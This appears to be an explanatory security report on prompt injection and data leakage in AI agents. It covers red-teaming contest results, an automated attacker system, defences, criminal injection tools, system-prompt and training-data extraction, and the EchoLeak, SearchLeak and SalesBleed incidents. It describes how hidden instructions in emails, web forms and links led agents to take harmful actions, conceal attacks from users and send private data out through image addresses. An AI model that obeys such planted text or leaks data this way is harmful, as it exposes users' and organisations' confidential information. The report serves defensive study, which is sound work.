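| Agents | Used text-based tools | Used text-based tools, wrote code or operated a screen |
| Concealment from the user | Not required | Required in most scenarios |

The overall rates are similar by coincidence, since the models, tasks and rules differed. Success was harder in the Arena in one respect, because an attack usually had to go unnoticed. Users tend to read only an agent's final reply, not the long log of tool calls, so an attack that leaves no trace in the reply may never be discovered.

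Each Arena scenario consisted of a harmless task, a harmful action and one passage of outside content that the participant could write. The 464 participants could see the conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to trigger. A program checked whether the agent took the harmful action. A language model graded the agent's reply on whether it concealed the attack, and in some scenarios on whether it also misled the user about what the agent had done. Thirty-two scenarios used both checks, seven used only the program and two used only the language model.

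Participants broke every model, with success rates of 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.8% against Moonshot's Kimi K2, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. These models date from 2025 and their developers have since replaced them, so the rates are better evidence of the spread between companies than of how any current product performs. As in the 2025 contest, a model's general ability explained little of its resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had almost the same score on a hard science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

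Participants got even Opus 4.5, which had the lowest attack success rate, to misbehave in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly steady pace against every model, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, while none of those that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus. One template, with small changes of wording, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks may exploit weaknesses that models share in how they follow instructions. For a red team, an attack that works on a strong model is worth trying on weaker ones, but if an attack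 that worked on a weak model fails on another model, that is poor evidence that the other model is safe. The collected attacks succeeded 16% of the time on a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates don't predict how often attacks on a deployed agent will succeed. Real attackers rarely see the victim's conversation or know which tools the agent has, and the organisers had vendors switch off their guardrails. The researchers therefore describe the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. However, the figures average over all participants, including beginners and people testing half-formed ideas, and the rules prevented multi-turn attacks.

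### Automated attacks

Human contests are slow and expensive, so researchers have been trying to automate them. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes PIMiner, a system in which one language model attacks another. Earlier systems either started from scratch on each new task or needed thousands of queries to train an attacker that often worked on only one target. PIMiner instead keeps written notes on what has worked, what has failed and in which circumstances. For each new task, it looks up the most relevant notes and revises its attack after each failure, up to ten times.

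In tests published in August 2026, PIMiner practised on 20 Arena scenarios and was tested on the other 21. Within ten tries, it succeeded in 16 of the 21 against Gemini 2.5 Pro (76.2%), 13 against OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (61.9%), nine against Claude Sonnet 4.5 (42.9%) and one against Claude Opus 4.5 (4.8%). Of these models, it had practised only on Sonnet 4.5. With 21 scenarios, a single success changes a rate by almost five percentage points. The ranking is more reliable than the exact rates, since it broadly matches the human contest and a second set of 30 tasks gave similar results. On that second set, PIMiner also succeeded in 93.3% of the tasks it could try against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model, so a later release date doesn't guarantee better resistance.

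Wang and colleagues report that PIMiner's first attempt succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 in 28.6% of scenarios, compared with a 1.0% success rate for human attempts in the Arena. The comparison favors PIMiner because the Arena's rate counts every attempt, including those that participants abandoned without submitting them for judging, and because PIMiner had notes from practice on similar tasks and on the same model. The more important result is the cost of that practice, which the researchers estimate at about $20 in queries to the target models, excluding the subscription that ran the attacking model. A company or an attacker could afford to repeat such a test whenever the company changes its system prompt.

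### Training and detection

Ye and colleagues conclude that current training mostly teaches models to recognise familiar attacks. A model that relies only on this ability will miss unfamiliar attacks, which would explain why models with nearly perfect scores on standard injection tests still fail when people adapt their attacks to them. If a model can instead identify where a piece of text came from, it can ignore any command in that text, however the attacker words it.

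The gap between companies in the Arena shows that training makes a difference, but training a model specifically to resist injection doesn't guarantee a good result. Meta's SecAlign-70B was built to resist injection. The organisers kept up to nine successful attacks per model and scenario, and ended up with 217 against SecAlign compared with 44 against Opus 4.5, even though SecAlign could not attempt the scenarios that involved images.

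More training examples may not help either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times. An agent that learns to distrust all requests to upload files will also sometimes refuse its own user's requests.

A detection guardrail sits in front of the model to find injections in incoming text, or behind it to stop suspicious tool calls. The main difficulty is that harmless text can look like an injection. When Google searched the public web for injections in 2026, most of the text that matched known patterns was harmless because it came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. Google needed a pattern search, then a language model to judge the intent of each passage, then human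 reviewers. A guardrail on a live assistant has to decide in moments, usually without a human reviewer. If it blocks too much, a security analyst can't use the assistant to read the news. An attacker can get past a guardrail that looks only for known wording by rewording the command.

The probes from the role-confusion research might serve as another kind of detector. If they show that the model is treating a passage with a tool's tag as a user's request, the application could stop before the model replies. Ye and colleagues propose this as a question for future research, so it is not yet a proven defence.

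### Separating trusted from untrusted data

Every model in the Arena failed, so Dziemian and colleagues call for defences in the system around the model that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from influencing which steps it takes. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes one such design, which divides the work between two models.

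Suppose a user wants the date of a meeting copied from a colleague's email into a calendar. One model sees only this request and writes a plan to find the email, extract the date and create the event. Another model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the date. Ordinary code carries out the plan and checks each step against rules about where data may go. A command hidden in the email can't add a step, because the model that writes the plan never reads it. The command could still make the other model return the wrong date, so the design protects the agent's actions better than the accuracy of its answers.

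This protection makes an agent less flexible. A user who says "deal with whatever this email asks for" wants the email to determine the steps, which the design prevents. Many of the most useful tasks for agents are like this. A coding agent, for example, often has to read a project's instructions before it knows what to do. Developers can have a person approve the risky steps instead, but people who get too many approval requests stop reading them, as Microsoft's red team found.

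The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made the general case for containment in a December 2025 article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Programmers largely solved SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never runs the data as a command. The NCSC argues that language models offer no equivalent, because a model only predicts what text comes next and has no internal boundary between an instruction and the material the instruction is about. The agency therefore warns that developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

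The NCSC advises making attacks harder, watching for them and, above all, limiting the damage with safeguards that don't depend on a model's judgement. The kitchen shop could write its refund limit into the refund tool, so that no wording would produce a larger refund. If the remaining risk is too high, the NCSC says, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

Ye and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful, since they regard building a model that reliably tells its sources apart as an open research problem rather than an impossibility. But nobody has yet demonstrated such a model. Gavish, who works on Google's AI security team, writes that indirect injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". It is sensible for anyone deploying an agent now to assume that some injections will succeed, which makes the agent's permissions at least as important as its resistance to injection.

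### Criminal use in 2026

Most of the evidence about injection comes from researchers, but by 2026 security companies were also finding attempts on live websites. Google searched monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages and found mostly pranks, attempts to keep AI programs off a site, and text meant to make assistants recommend one business over others. A few injections tried to steal data and others to delete files, but they were crude, and many looked like experiments. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

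Google gave no absolute count, so this increase could be from a very low base. Its method also probably missed some attacks, because the snapshots exclude email and most social media, and the search started from wording that researchers already knew. Google could see the text on a page but not whether any agent had followed it.

In March 2026, Unit 42 reported more ambitious attempts, including ones to make unauthorised payments, leak sensitive information and promote a phishing site that imitated a betting company. Its most detailed case is the scam advert, a page selling "military" glasses with a fake discount and fake comments. The page contained 24 separate attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working advert checker. It ranks injections by what the attacker wanted because it has little information about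 which ones work. Its report is therefore good evidence of criminals' intentions but weak evidence of harm.

Attackers were still targeting payments in the summer. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments.

A business whose AI agents use outside services may receive prompt injections from suppliers as well as from criminals. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and for the agents' operating instructions. The company described this as part of its anti-abuse measures and said in December that it would stop.

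Criminals can also buy prompt injection tools. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes sellers developing and advertising them on closed criminal forums. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that subscriptions start at about $150 a month and that the tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing instructions for AI agents. Proofpoint, which sells email security, could not tell how reliably agents follow these instructions. It also found that criminals still rely mostly on deceiving people, because that continues to work.

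## Leakage of the system prompt, planted secrets and training data

Users can sometimes get confidential information out of a model with an ordinary question. Suppose a visitor asks the kitchen shop's assistant for an example of a delivery problem, and the reply includes a woman's name, address and phone number. These details may come from the system prompt, from something else in the model's context (all the text it receives before it replies), from another customer's conversation or from the model's training data. The model may also have invented them, in which case they aren't a leak. The shop has to find out which explanation is right because each calls for a different fix.

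### What proves each kind of leak

| Claim | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model revealed its system prompt | The output matches the developers' own copy | The output reads like a system prompt |
| It revealed a secret in its context | The output contains a random string that testers planted there | The output contains something that looks like a password |
| It revealed another user's input | One test account receives a random string that only another test account typed | A reply seems to refer to someone else's conversation |
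| It revealed training data | A long passage matches a known training document, and the prompt did not supply it | The output contains a realistic name and address |

A planted random string works as a marker because the model can't realistically guess it. There are about 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> possible strings of 16 letters and digits, so a model that has never seen the planted one has practically no chance of producing it, even over millions of attempts. An ordinary word is a weaker marker because a model might produce it by coincidence.

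If a planted string appears in what looks like a leaked system prompt, it proves only that the string itself is genuine. The model may have paraphrased or invented the rest. Testers can trace a leak by planting a different string in each place, including any emails and documents the assistant can search. A string planted after the model was trained can't have come from its training data. A model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless the application passes it on or someone trains the model on it, so a string planted in one test account that appears in another usually points to a fault in how the application stores conversations.

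Realistic personal data in an answer does not prove a leak, because language models can make it up. A model has learned which surnames are common and what a phone number looks like. Even a working email address may be a guess, since many companies build addresses from their employees' names. Testers therefore have to look for the woman's record in the shop's database and in the training data. If it exists, they also need logs to determine whether the assistant looked it up, read it in its context or found it on the web.

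### System prompts

A red team working for the shop can compare a leaked system prompt with the original, but an outsider can't. *Just Ask* (2026), which describes attacks on leading models through their ordinary interfaces, relies on consistency instead. It counts an extraction as successful if one technique gives stable results over repeated attempts and different techniques produce text with a similar meaning. Consistency is reasonable evidence because invented prompts tend to vary. But a model could give the same wrong answer every time, for example if it has learned what system prompts usually contain.

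An extracted system prompt can be judged by its usefulness to an attacker as well as its similarity to the original. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) proposes measuring how much the extracted prompt helps with a later attack, such as an injection that hijacks an agent's task. By this measure, a rough paraphrase that names a shop's refund tool could be more useful than a near-perfect copy that omits it. Microsoft doesn't class a revealed system prompt as a vulnerability in itself, so a finding should also record what the prompt revealed.

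### Singapore's red-teaming challenge

At an event in Singapore in January 2026, more than 80 testers from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to extract hidden strings, or "flags", from seven simulated AI applications. IMDA, the government agency that regulates and promotes Singapore's digital sector, organised the event (IMDA, 2026). The testers included linguists and sociologists as well as AI and security specialists. They had three hours to test the applications, half in English and half in a language from their own country, such as Khmer or Japanese, using the same seven applications for both. The applications ran on two open models with 27 billion parameters each: Google's Gemma 3 and SEA-LION, a version of Gemma from AI Singapore.

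Each tester had different flags, so nobody could score points by copying a colleague's. The simplest application, BabyGPT, had a flag in its system prompt and almost no protection. GPT101 added stricter instructions, a keyword filter and a second model that monitored the conversation. A vending machine assistant released its flag if a tester talked it into an improper sale. The other four applications were a coding assistant, a research assistant, a file assistant and an invoice processor, and their weaknesses lay mostly in their tools, cloud settings or image processing.

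Every tester found at least one flag in each language, but only six found all of them. IMDA sorted the attacks into four types and calculated the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Attack type | What the tester does | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic asymmetry | Words a request so that the application misses its purpose in that language | 48.15% | 58.90% |
| Token sensitivity | Asks for the secret in an altered form, or varies the spelling of the request | 21.59% | 52.54% |
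| Social and cultural bypasses | Uses politeness, authority or local customs | 37.56% | 26.26% |
| Instructional displacement | Presents the request as a technical task or claims that circumstances have changed | 46.28% | 47.25% |

The applications did worse in regional languages than in English against every type of attack except social and cultural bypasses, where formal English that resembled an administrator's command worked well. The gap is clearest for token sensitivity, where attacks succeeded more than twice as often in regional languages, and too small to mean much for instructional displacement. IMDA doesn't give the number of attempts behind each rate, and the regional figures are averages across countries, which may hide large differences between languages. One tester asked the same question in Khmer and English, and got a flag on the first attempt in Khmer but only after 58 attempts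 in English.

Identical prompts in the same language also produced different outcomes. Cambodian testers twice asked BabyGPT a harmless general question in Khmer. Once it offered to help with writing, and once it disclosed its whole flag and told the user to keep it secret. Only the flag in the set-up differed. IMDA suspects that the model split the disclosed flag into unusual tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, and so failed to apply its instruction to the whole string. But a model's output varies from run to run even with the same flag, so one run with each flag can't establish the cause. IMDA recommends repeating each test.

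Finding the exact planted secret in a model's output proves a leak, but checking only for exact matches misses partial leaks. In one English test of GPT101, the password was "sunflower". The assistant refused to reveal it, then hinted that it was something a gardener might grow. IMDA recorded this as no leak, although the hint would have helped an attacker.

These success rates are weak evidence about stronger systems. In one successful Japanese attack, BabyGPT revealed a system prompt that described security as no concern and the user as completely trustworthy, which no sensible developer would write for a real product. The leading commercial models are also much larger and have more safety training and better guardrails. But The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that model size was a poor guide to security in Gray Swan's 2025 contest.

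The challenge is more useful for deciding what to test. A refusal in English may not hold in Khmer, as Wei and colleagues' account of mismatched generalisation would predict. A tester can check this on any system with little effort. In *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, IMDA staff told GovInsider that many safety evaluations still concentrate on English. The results also apply fairly directly to businesses that run small open models with little protection. IMDA advises developers to consider a model's unreliability when deciding what sensitive data it can access.

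### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Training data is harder to keep away from a model, because the model may have memorised some of it. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The researchers generated 600,000 samples and selected 1,800 to which the model assigned an abnormally high probability. Of these, 604 contained text copied word for word from the training data, according to the researchers' account quoted in Schneier on Security's *Extracting Personal Information from Large Language Models Like GPT-2* (2021).

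Researchers checked 1,800 suspicious-looking GPT-2 samples for matches in the training data and confirmed 604. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that 46 of the 604 named individuals from sources other than news, and 32 contained people's contact details. Google's *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (2020) describes a case in which GPT-2 continued a short phrase with a real person's full name, phone number, email address and physical address. About two thirds of the samples did not yield a confirmed match, so the researchers would have greatly overestimated the leak if they had not checked.

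ChatGPT was a more difficult target because OpenAI had trained it to hold conversations, so it no longer just continued whatever text it received. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues told it to repeat one word forever. It eventually stopped and produced other text, which was often mostly nonsense, but a small part came directly from the training data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that the attack produced training data 150 times more often than ordinary use did.

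OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training data, so the researchers compared the output with a large collection of text that the company had probably used. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words.

### How long a match has to be

A long match is convincing evidence of memorisation. The probability that a model produces a particular passage is the product of the probabilities of each token. Even if every token in a 50-token passage had a 90% chance, the chance of getting all 50 right would be 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. Most tokens in unfamiliar text are much less predictable, so a model will almost never reproduce a long passage it hasn't memorised. Short matches are weaker evidence, since anyone might write "two cups on the table".

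Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often short matches are wrongly counted as memorisation. They gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 similar passages written after its training ended. When they asked for the next ten tokens, the model got 7.54% of the training passages exactly right. The estimated rate for passages it couldn't have memorised was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions could be false positives. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single match behind the second figure was text that probably appeared elsewhere in the training data.

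Comparisons like this also show when a prompt supplies the answer. A capable model will repeat a new sentence as readily as a famous one if asked to. A more elaborate method searches for a prompt that makes the model produce a chosen sentence. An earlier study used this method on a well-known quotation from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky as evidence of memorisation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used it to make Llama 2 13B, released in 2023, produce a basketball player's remark from 2026, which could not have been in its training data. The model may well have memorised the Gretzky quotation, but this method couldn't prove it.

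A model can also memorise text that no attacker could realistically extract. If each attempt has probability *p* of producing a passage, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so a 95% chance takes about 3/*p* attempts. A comparison of *The Da Vinci Code* with a later book by the same author gave evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of the former, but only 12.3% was extractable word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some of the other memorised passages had such low probabilities that an attacker making a thousand attempts a second would need longer than the age of the universe to extract them.

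### Whole books

Most of the recent evidence concerns books, because authors are suing AI companies for copying them. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with publicly downloadable weights on 200 books. They moved through each book in small steps, gave the model 50 tokens at a time and calculated its probability of producing the next 50 exactly.

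Most models had not memorised most of the books, but there were exceptions. For Llama 3.1 70B, passages with at least a 1% chance of extraction covered 90.89% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, but only 0.38% of the novel *Sandman Slim*. From the first few words of *Harry Potter*, the researchers got the model to reproduce nearly the entire book. An average across all books would not have shown this, because the model had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled at random from the collection.

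Commercial models have safeguards against this kind of copying. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports tests of four such models in August and September 2025. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues supplied the opening of a book, asked for the exact continuation and then repeatedly asked for more. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

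| Model | Needed a jailbreak | Share of book extracted | Longest passage | Cost of requesting continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

As a control, the researchers tried the method on a novel published in July 2025, after all four models were trained, and it failed at the first step. They used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank them. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it may have memorised more. The researchers extracted 10% or less of most of the other books. These models are now old, but the results show that safeguards on widely used products failed to stop large-scale copying.

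A third study shows how much the result depends on what researchers count. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reported in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that three commercial models, after extra training in turning plot summaries into prose, reproduced up to 85–90% of books that weren't in that training. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objected that this figure counts any run of five matching words, pooled from 100 attempts at each excerpt. The summaries contained names, events and some phrases from the books, so a good writer might recreate many short runs without having memorised anything. In 24 of the 243 results, reported coverage was 20–51%, even though no single reply matched its excerpt for more than 20 words in a row.

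Cooper went public after prospective plaintiffs asked about using the study in copyright cases. A revised version of the study breaks down the matches by length. When the extra training used a different author's books, about 77% of the words counted were in runs of five to nine words and fewer than 6% were in runs of 50 or more. But for GPT-4o and *Coraline*, the longer runs covered 68.9% of the book. Cooper also accepts that the longest passages, some hundreds of words long, are real extraction. The extra training therefore seems to bring out memorised text, but the 85–90% figure isn't comparable with the percentages for Claude or Gemini. The revision also adds comparisons with unrelated books, though Cooper had asked for the whole procedure to be repeated on books published after the models' training.

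Famous books are unusually easy to extract because the web has many copies and quotations of them. A customer's record may appear in training data only once, so extracting *Harry Potter* doesn't show that an attacker could recover that record. GPT-2's disclosure of a real person's contact details shows only that such leaks are possible.

### Membership tests

When a model won't reproduce a document, a tester can still try to infer whether the document was in its training data. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes the usual approach, called membership inference. The tester scores the document, for example by how well the model predicts its words, and classifies it as training data if the score passes a threshold. A looser threshold catches more training documents but produces more false positives.

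*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das et al., 2024) argues that nobody can calculate such an attack's false positive rate on a commercial model. A tester would have to know how the model would behave if its developer had left the document out of the training data, which would mean training it again. Comparing the document with newer ones doesn't solve the problem, because newer documents mention different events and may be less predictable for that reason alone.

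Another difficulty with membership tests is that a model can be familiar with a book's contents without having been trained on the book. In one thought experiment, J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that was never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because its training data would include reviews and encyclopedia articles about him. A membership test could therefore wrongly indicate that the model was trained on the books. At best, a positive result makes it more probable that a document was in the training data.

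Zhang and colleagues accept both long word-for-word matches and planted strings as proof that a model was trained on particular data. Suppose a company adds a random nine-digit number to a document before a developer collects it. A tester later ranks the real number and all the alternatives by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model never learned the real number, it is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it lands in the top *k* of *N* numbers is at most *k*/*N*. For example, it would land in the top 1% no more than 1% of the time. The number has to be meaningless, so that nobody repeats it elsewhere, and the tester needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

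The kitchen shop could use this method if it trained a model on its own support records. It would add fictional customers with random order numbers to the records, then check how the trained model ranked those numbers. A high rank would show that the model had memorised them. Testers would still have to get the assistant to write one out to prove that a visitor could obtain them.

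## Leakage of connected business data through an AI application

An assistant connected to the kitchen shop's database can leak customers' records even if the model was never trained on them. The assistant can look up current records, such as a customer's address, whenever it needs them, and so can an attacker who takes control of it with a prompt injection.

### Three conditions for a leak

In June 2025, Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an AI application: the application has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send data outside.

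Private data is anything the attacker isn't entitled to see, from a payroll file to the user's earlier messages. Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker could have created. The way out can be an obvious one, such as a tool that sends email, or a less obvious one, such as a link in the assistant's answer or an image that the user's browser loads from another site. Links and images can leak data because the request to the other site can include it.

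To leak data this way, an attacker needs the assistant to read untrusted content, have access to private data, and have a way to send that data out. The untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions, which the model may follow because it can't reliably identify the source of the text it reads. Removing any one of the three conditions stops the leak, though the assistant may still be unsafe in other ways.

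| Condition removed | How the kitchen shop could remove it | Why the leak fails | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | Let the assistant read only public product pages | It has nothing confidential to send | Make it recommend a bad frying pan |
| Untrusted content | Keep reviews and incoming emails away from it | The attacker can't give it instructions | Look for a source that the shop wrongly trusts |
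| A way out | Block its outgoing requests and emails, and any outside links or images in its answers | The data never reaches the attacker | Make it give false answers or alter records |

The table covers cases where a stranger attacks the user. If the user is the attacker, the user's message is the untrusted content and the assistant's reply is how the data leaks. The shop can't remove either without shutting down the assistant, so it has to limit which records the assistant can fetch for that user.

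Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated data leaks through prompt injection since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left the application. Users probably notice this change less than they would notice an assistant losing access to their files or incoming email, which would make it much less useful to them.

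A business that connects its own tools can't count on a vendor to do this, since the dangerous combination may exist only in that business's setup. Sometimes a single tool meets all three conditions. Willison's example is a connector that gave AI agents access to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The agent could read private code and public bug reports, which anyone can file. It could also get the private code out by proposing changes to a project.

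Willison is also suspicious of guardrails that vendors advertise as catching 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. If a guardrail misses one malicious email in twenty and its mistakes are independent, an attacker who sends twenty different emails has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The best-documented example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Aim Labs, a security company's research team, found it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Ravia (2025) gives the team's own account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from public information in *EchoLeak*, but do not reproduce it.

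Copilot answers questions about an employee's work by searching their mailbox, files and chats, and the company's internal sites. Only employees can use it, so an outside attacker couldn't give it instructions directly. But the attacker needed only to email an employee who sometimes used Copilot, and didn't need a password, an account or malicious software.

The email contained instructions for the model. When the employee later asked Copilot a question that the email seemed relevant to, Copilot retrieved it along with genuine company documents. The instructions led Copilot to pick out sensitive information and put it in the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser displayed the answer, it requested the image, which sent the information to the attacker's server.

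Microsoft had anticipated much of this, so the attack had to get past several controls. A classifier that checks incoming content for injections let the email through. Ravia explains that such classifiers need a lot of training data and that good collections of real injections are scarce. A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers then missed some. These two failures would have been enough for an attacker to steal data, but only if the employee clicked a link.

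The last barrier was the browser's content security policy, a list of sites from which a page may load images. It blocked direct requests to the attacker's server, but the list was broad enough that requests could still reach the server indirectly. Copilot also normally cites the documents behind an answer, which might have alerted the employee to the strange email, but in this attack it didn't cite the email. The employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

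Researchers call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because browsers load images automatically, so the victim didn't have to open a link or an attachment. The attack still required the victim to ask Copilot a question and Copilot to retrieve the attacker's email. In Aim Labs' demonstration, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but Ravia doesn't report how often.

The attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history, emails and files Copilot had fetched, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the company. Copilot had to retrieve a document before it could leak it, so the attack exposed less than everything the employee could open. But the attacker didn't need to know what information the company had, because they could ask for the most sensitive information available.

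Microsoft completed the fix in May 2025 with a change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips some links and embedded images from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's external communications. Before the fix, as far as Aim Labs knew, no setting available to a company's administrators would have prevented the attack.

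Nobody has reported any malicious use of EchoLeak. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a database entry that reproduces Microsoft's advisory of 11 June, lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited. It gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Microsoft is better placed than anyone to check, since the attack ran through its servers, but it hasn't shown outsiders the evidence.

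Willison's list shows that researchers had been demonstrating injection attacks on commercial products for two years before EchoLeak. This makes it hard to accept Reddy and Gujral's claim that such attacks were largely considered theoretical until then. According to Ravia, the earlier attacks either required the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious resource or could steal only very limited data.

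Aim Labs also proposed the name "LLM scope violation" for an attack in which an outsider's text makes a model use data from inside the organisation. Ravia argues that a narrower category helps engineers design a specific defence, as happened with some older kinds of software flaw. Willison (2025) replies that the pattern is ordinary prompt injection and doesn't need its own term. Aim Labs offered guardrails against scope violations, so it had a commercial reason to promote the term.

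### Which defences would have stopped EchoLeak

Reddy and Gujral compare eight defences with the steps of the attack. They ran no experiments, so their comparison is a set of predictions. They expect four of the defences to prevent the final theft:

- a list of permitted web addresses for links and images
- a stricter content security policy
- a relay that loads only images the company has approved
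- human approval before Copilot uses outside content.

The first three block the routes by which data can leave. Reddy and Gujral expect the theft to get past defences that only label outside text or monitor outgoing traffic for personal data. Labels help a model distinguish outside text, but the model may still follow instructions in it. Monitoring may detect a theft only after the data has gone.

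They are inconsistent about one defence. They predict that the attack would still succeed if Copilot answered from internal sources by default, but elsewhere they write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if emails from unknown outsiders never inform answers about internal projects. The difference may be that a user can override a default. A firm rule would remove the untrusted content, so by Willison's reasoning the attack should fail.

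Such a rule would make Copilot less useful. A saleswoman preparing for a negotiation may want it to compare a customer's emails with her company's internal price list. Her request combines outside text with private data, and a company that allows such requests has to rely mainly on controlling how data can leave.

### SearchLeak and SalesBleed

Two disclosures in 2026 show how difficult it is to close every way out. The table compares them with EchoLeak.

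| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Enterprise search in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Salesforce Agentforce |
| Where the attacker's text enters | An email | A link | A public web form |
| What an employee has to do | Ask Copilot a question | Click the link | Have the agent process the record |
| Data within reach | Whatever is in Copilot's context | Emails, meetings and files that the employee can open | Customer records that the agent can query |
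| Fix | May 2025 | By 4 June 2026 | August and September 2026 |
| Known malicious use | None | None | None |

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a flaw that the security company found in the page employees use to search their organisation's emails and files. The attack depended on three failures. The page passed text from a link to the model as a request. A safeguard that neutralises web code in Copilot's answers took effect too late. The content security policy allowed a request that ended up at an outside server, as it had in EchoLeak, which Microsoft had fixed about a year earlier.

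The link led to a genuine Microsoft page, so the tools that companies use to screen links were unlikely to flag it, as The Next Web notes. Copilot also received the attacker's text in the place meant for the employee's own question. Even a model that could perfectly distinguish user input from document text would have treated it as the employee's question. Better training against indirect injection would probably not have helped, and Microsoft had to fix the page itself.

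Microsoft's advisory *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (4 June 2026) lists the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, as fully mitigated and not exploited, with no customer action required. The main disagreement is about severity. Microsoft labelled the flaw "Critical" but scored it only 6.5 out of 10. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 because its assessors judged that the attack needed no user action. Varonis' account supports Microsoft on that point, since the attack doesn't start until the victim clicks a link. But people routinely click Microsoft links at work, so this requirement offers little protection.

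Agentforce is Salesforce's system for building AI agents that work with a company's customer records. In September 2026, the security company Zenity published a set of flaws in it under the name SalesBleed. Poireault (2026) explains in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that many companies let potential customers submit their details through a public web form that saves them directly as a sales record. An attacker could put instructions in the form. When an employee later had an agent process the record, the agent followed the instructions and sent other customer data to the attacker.

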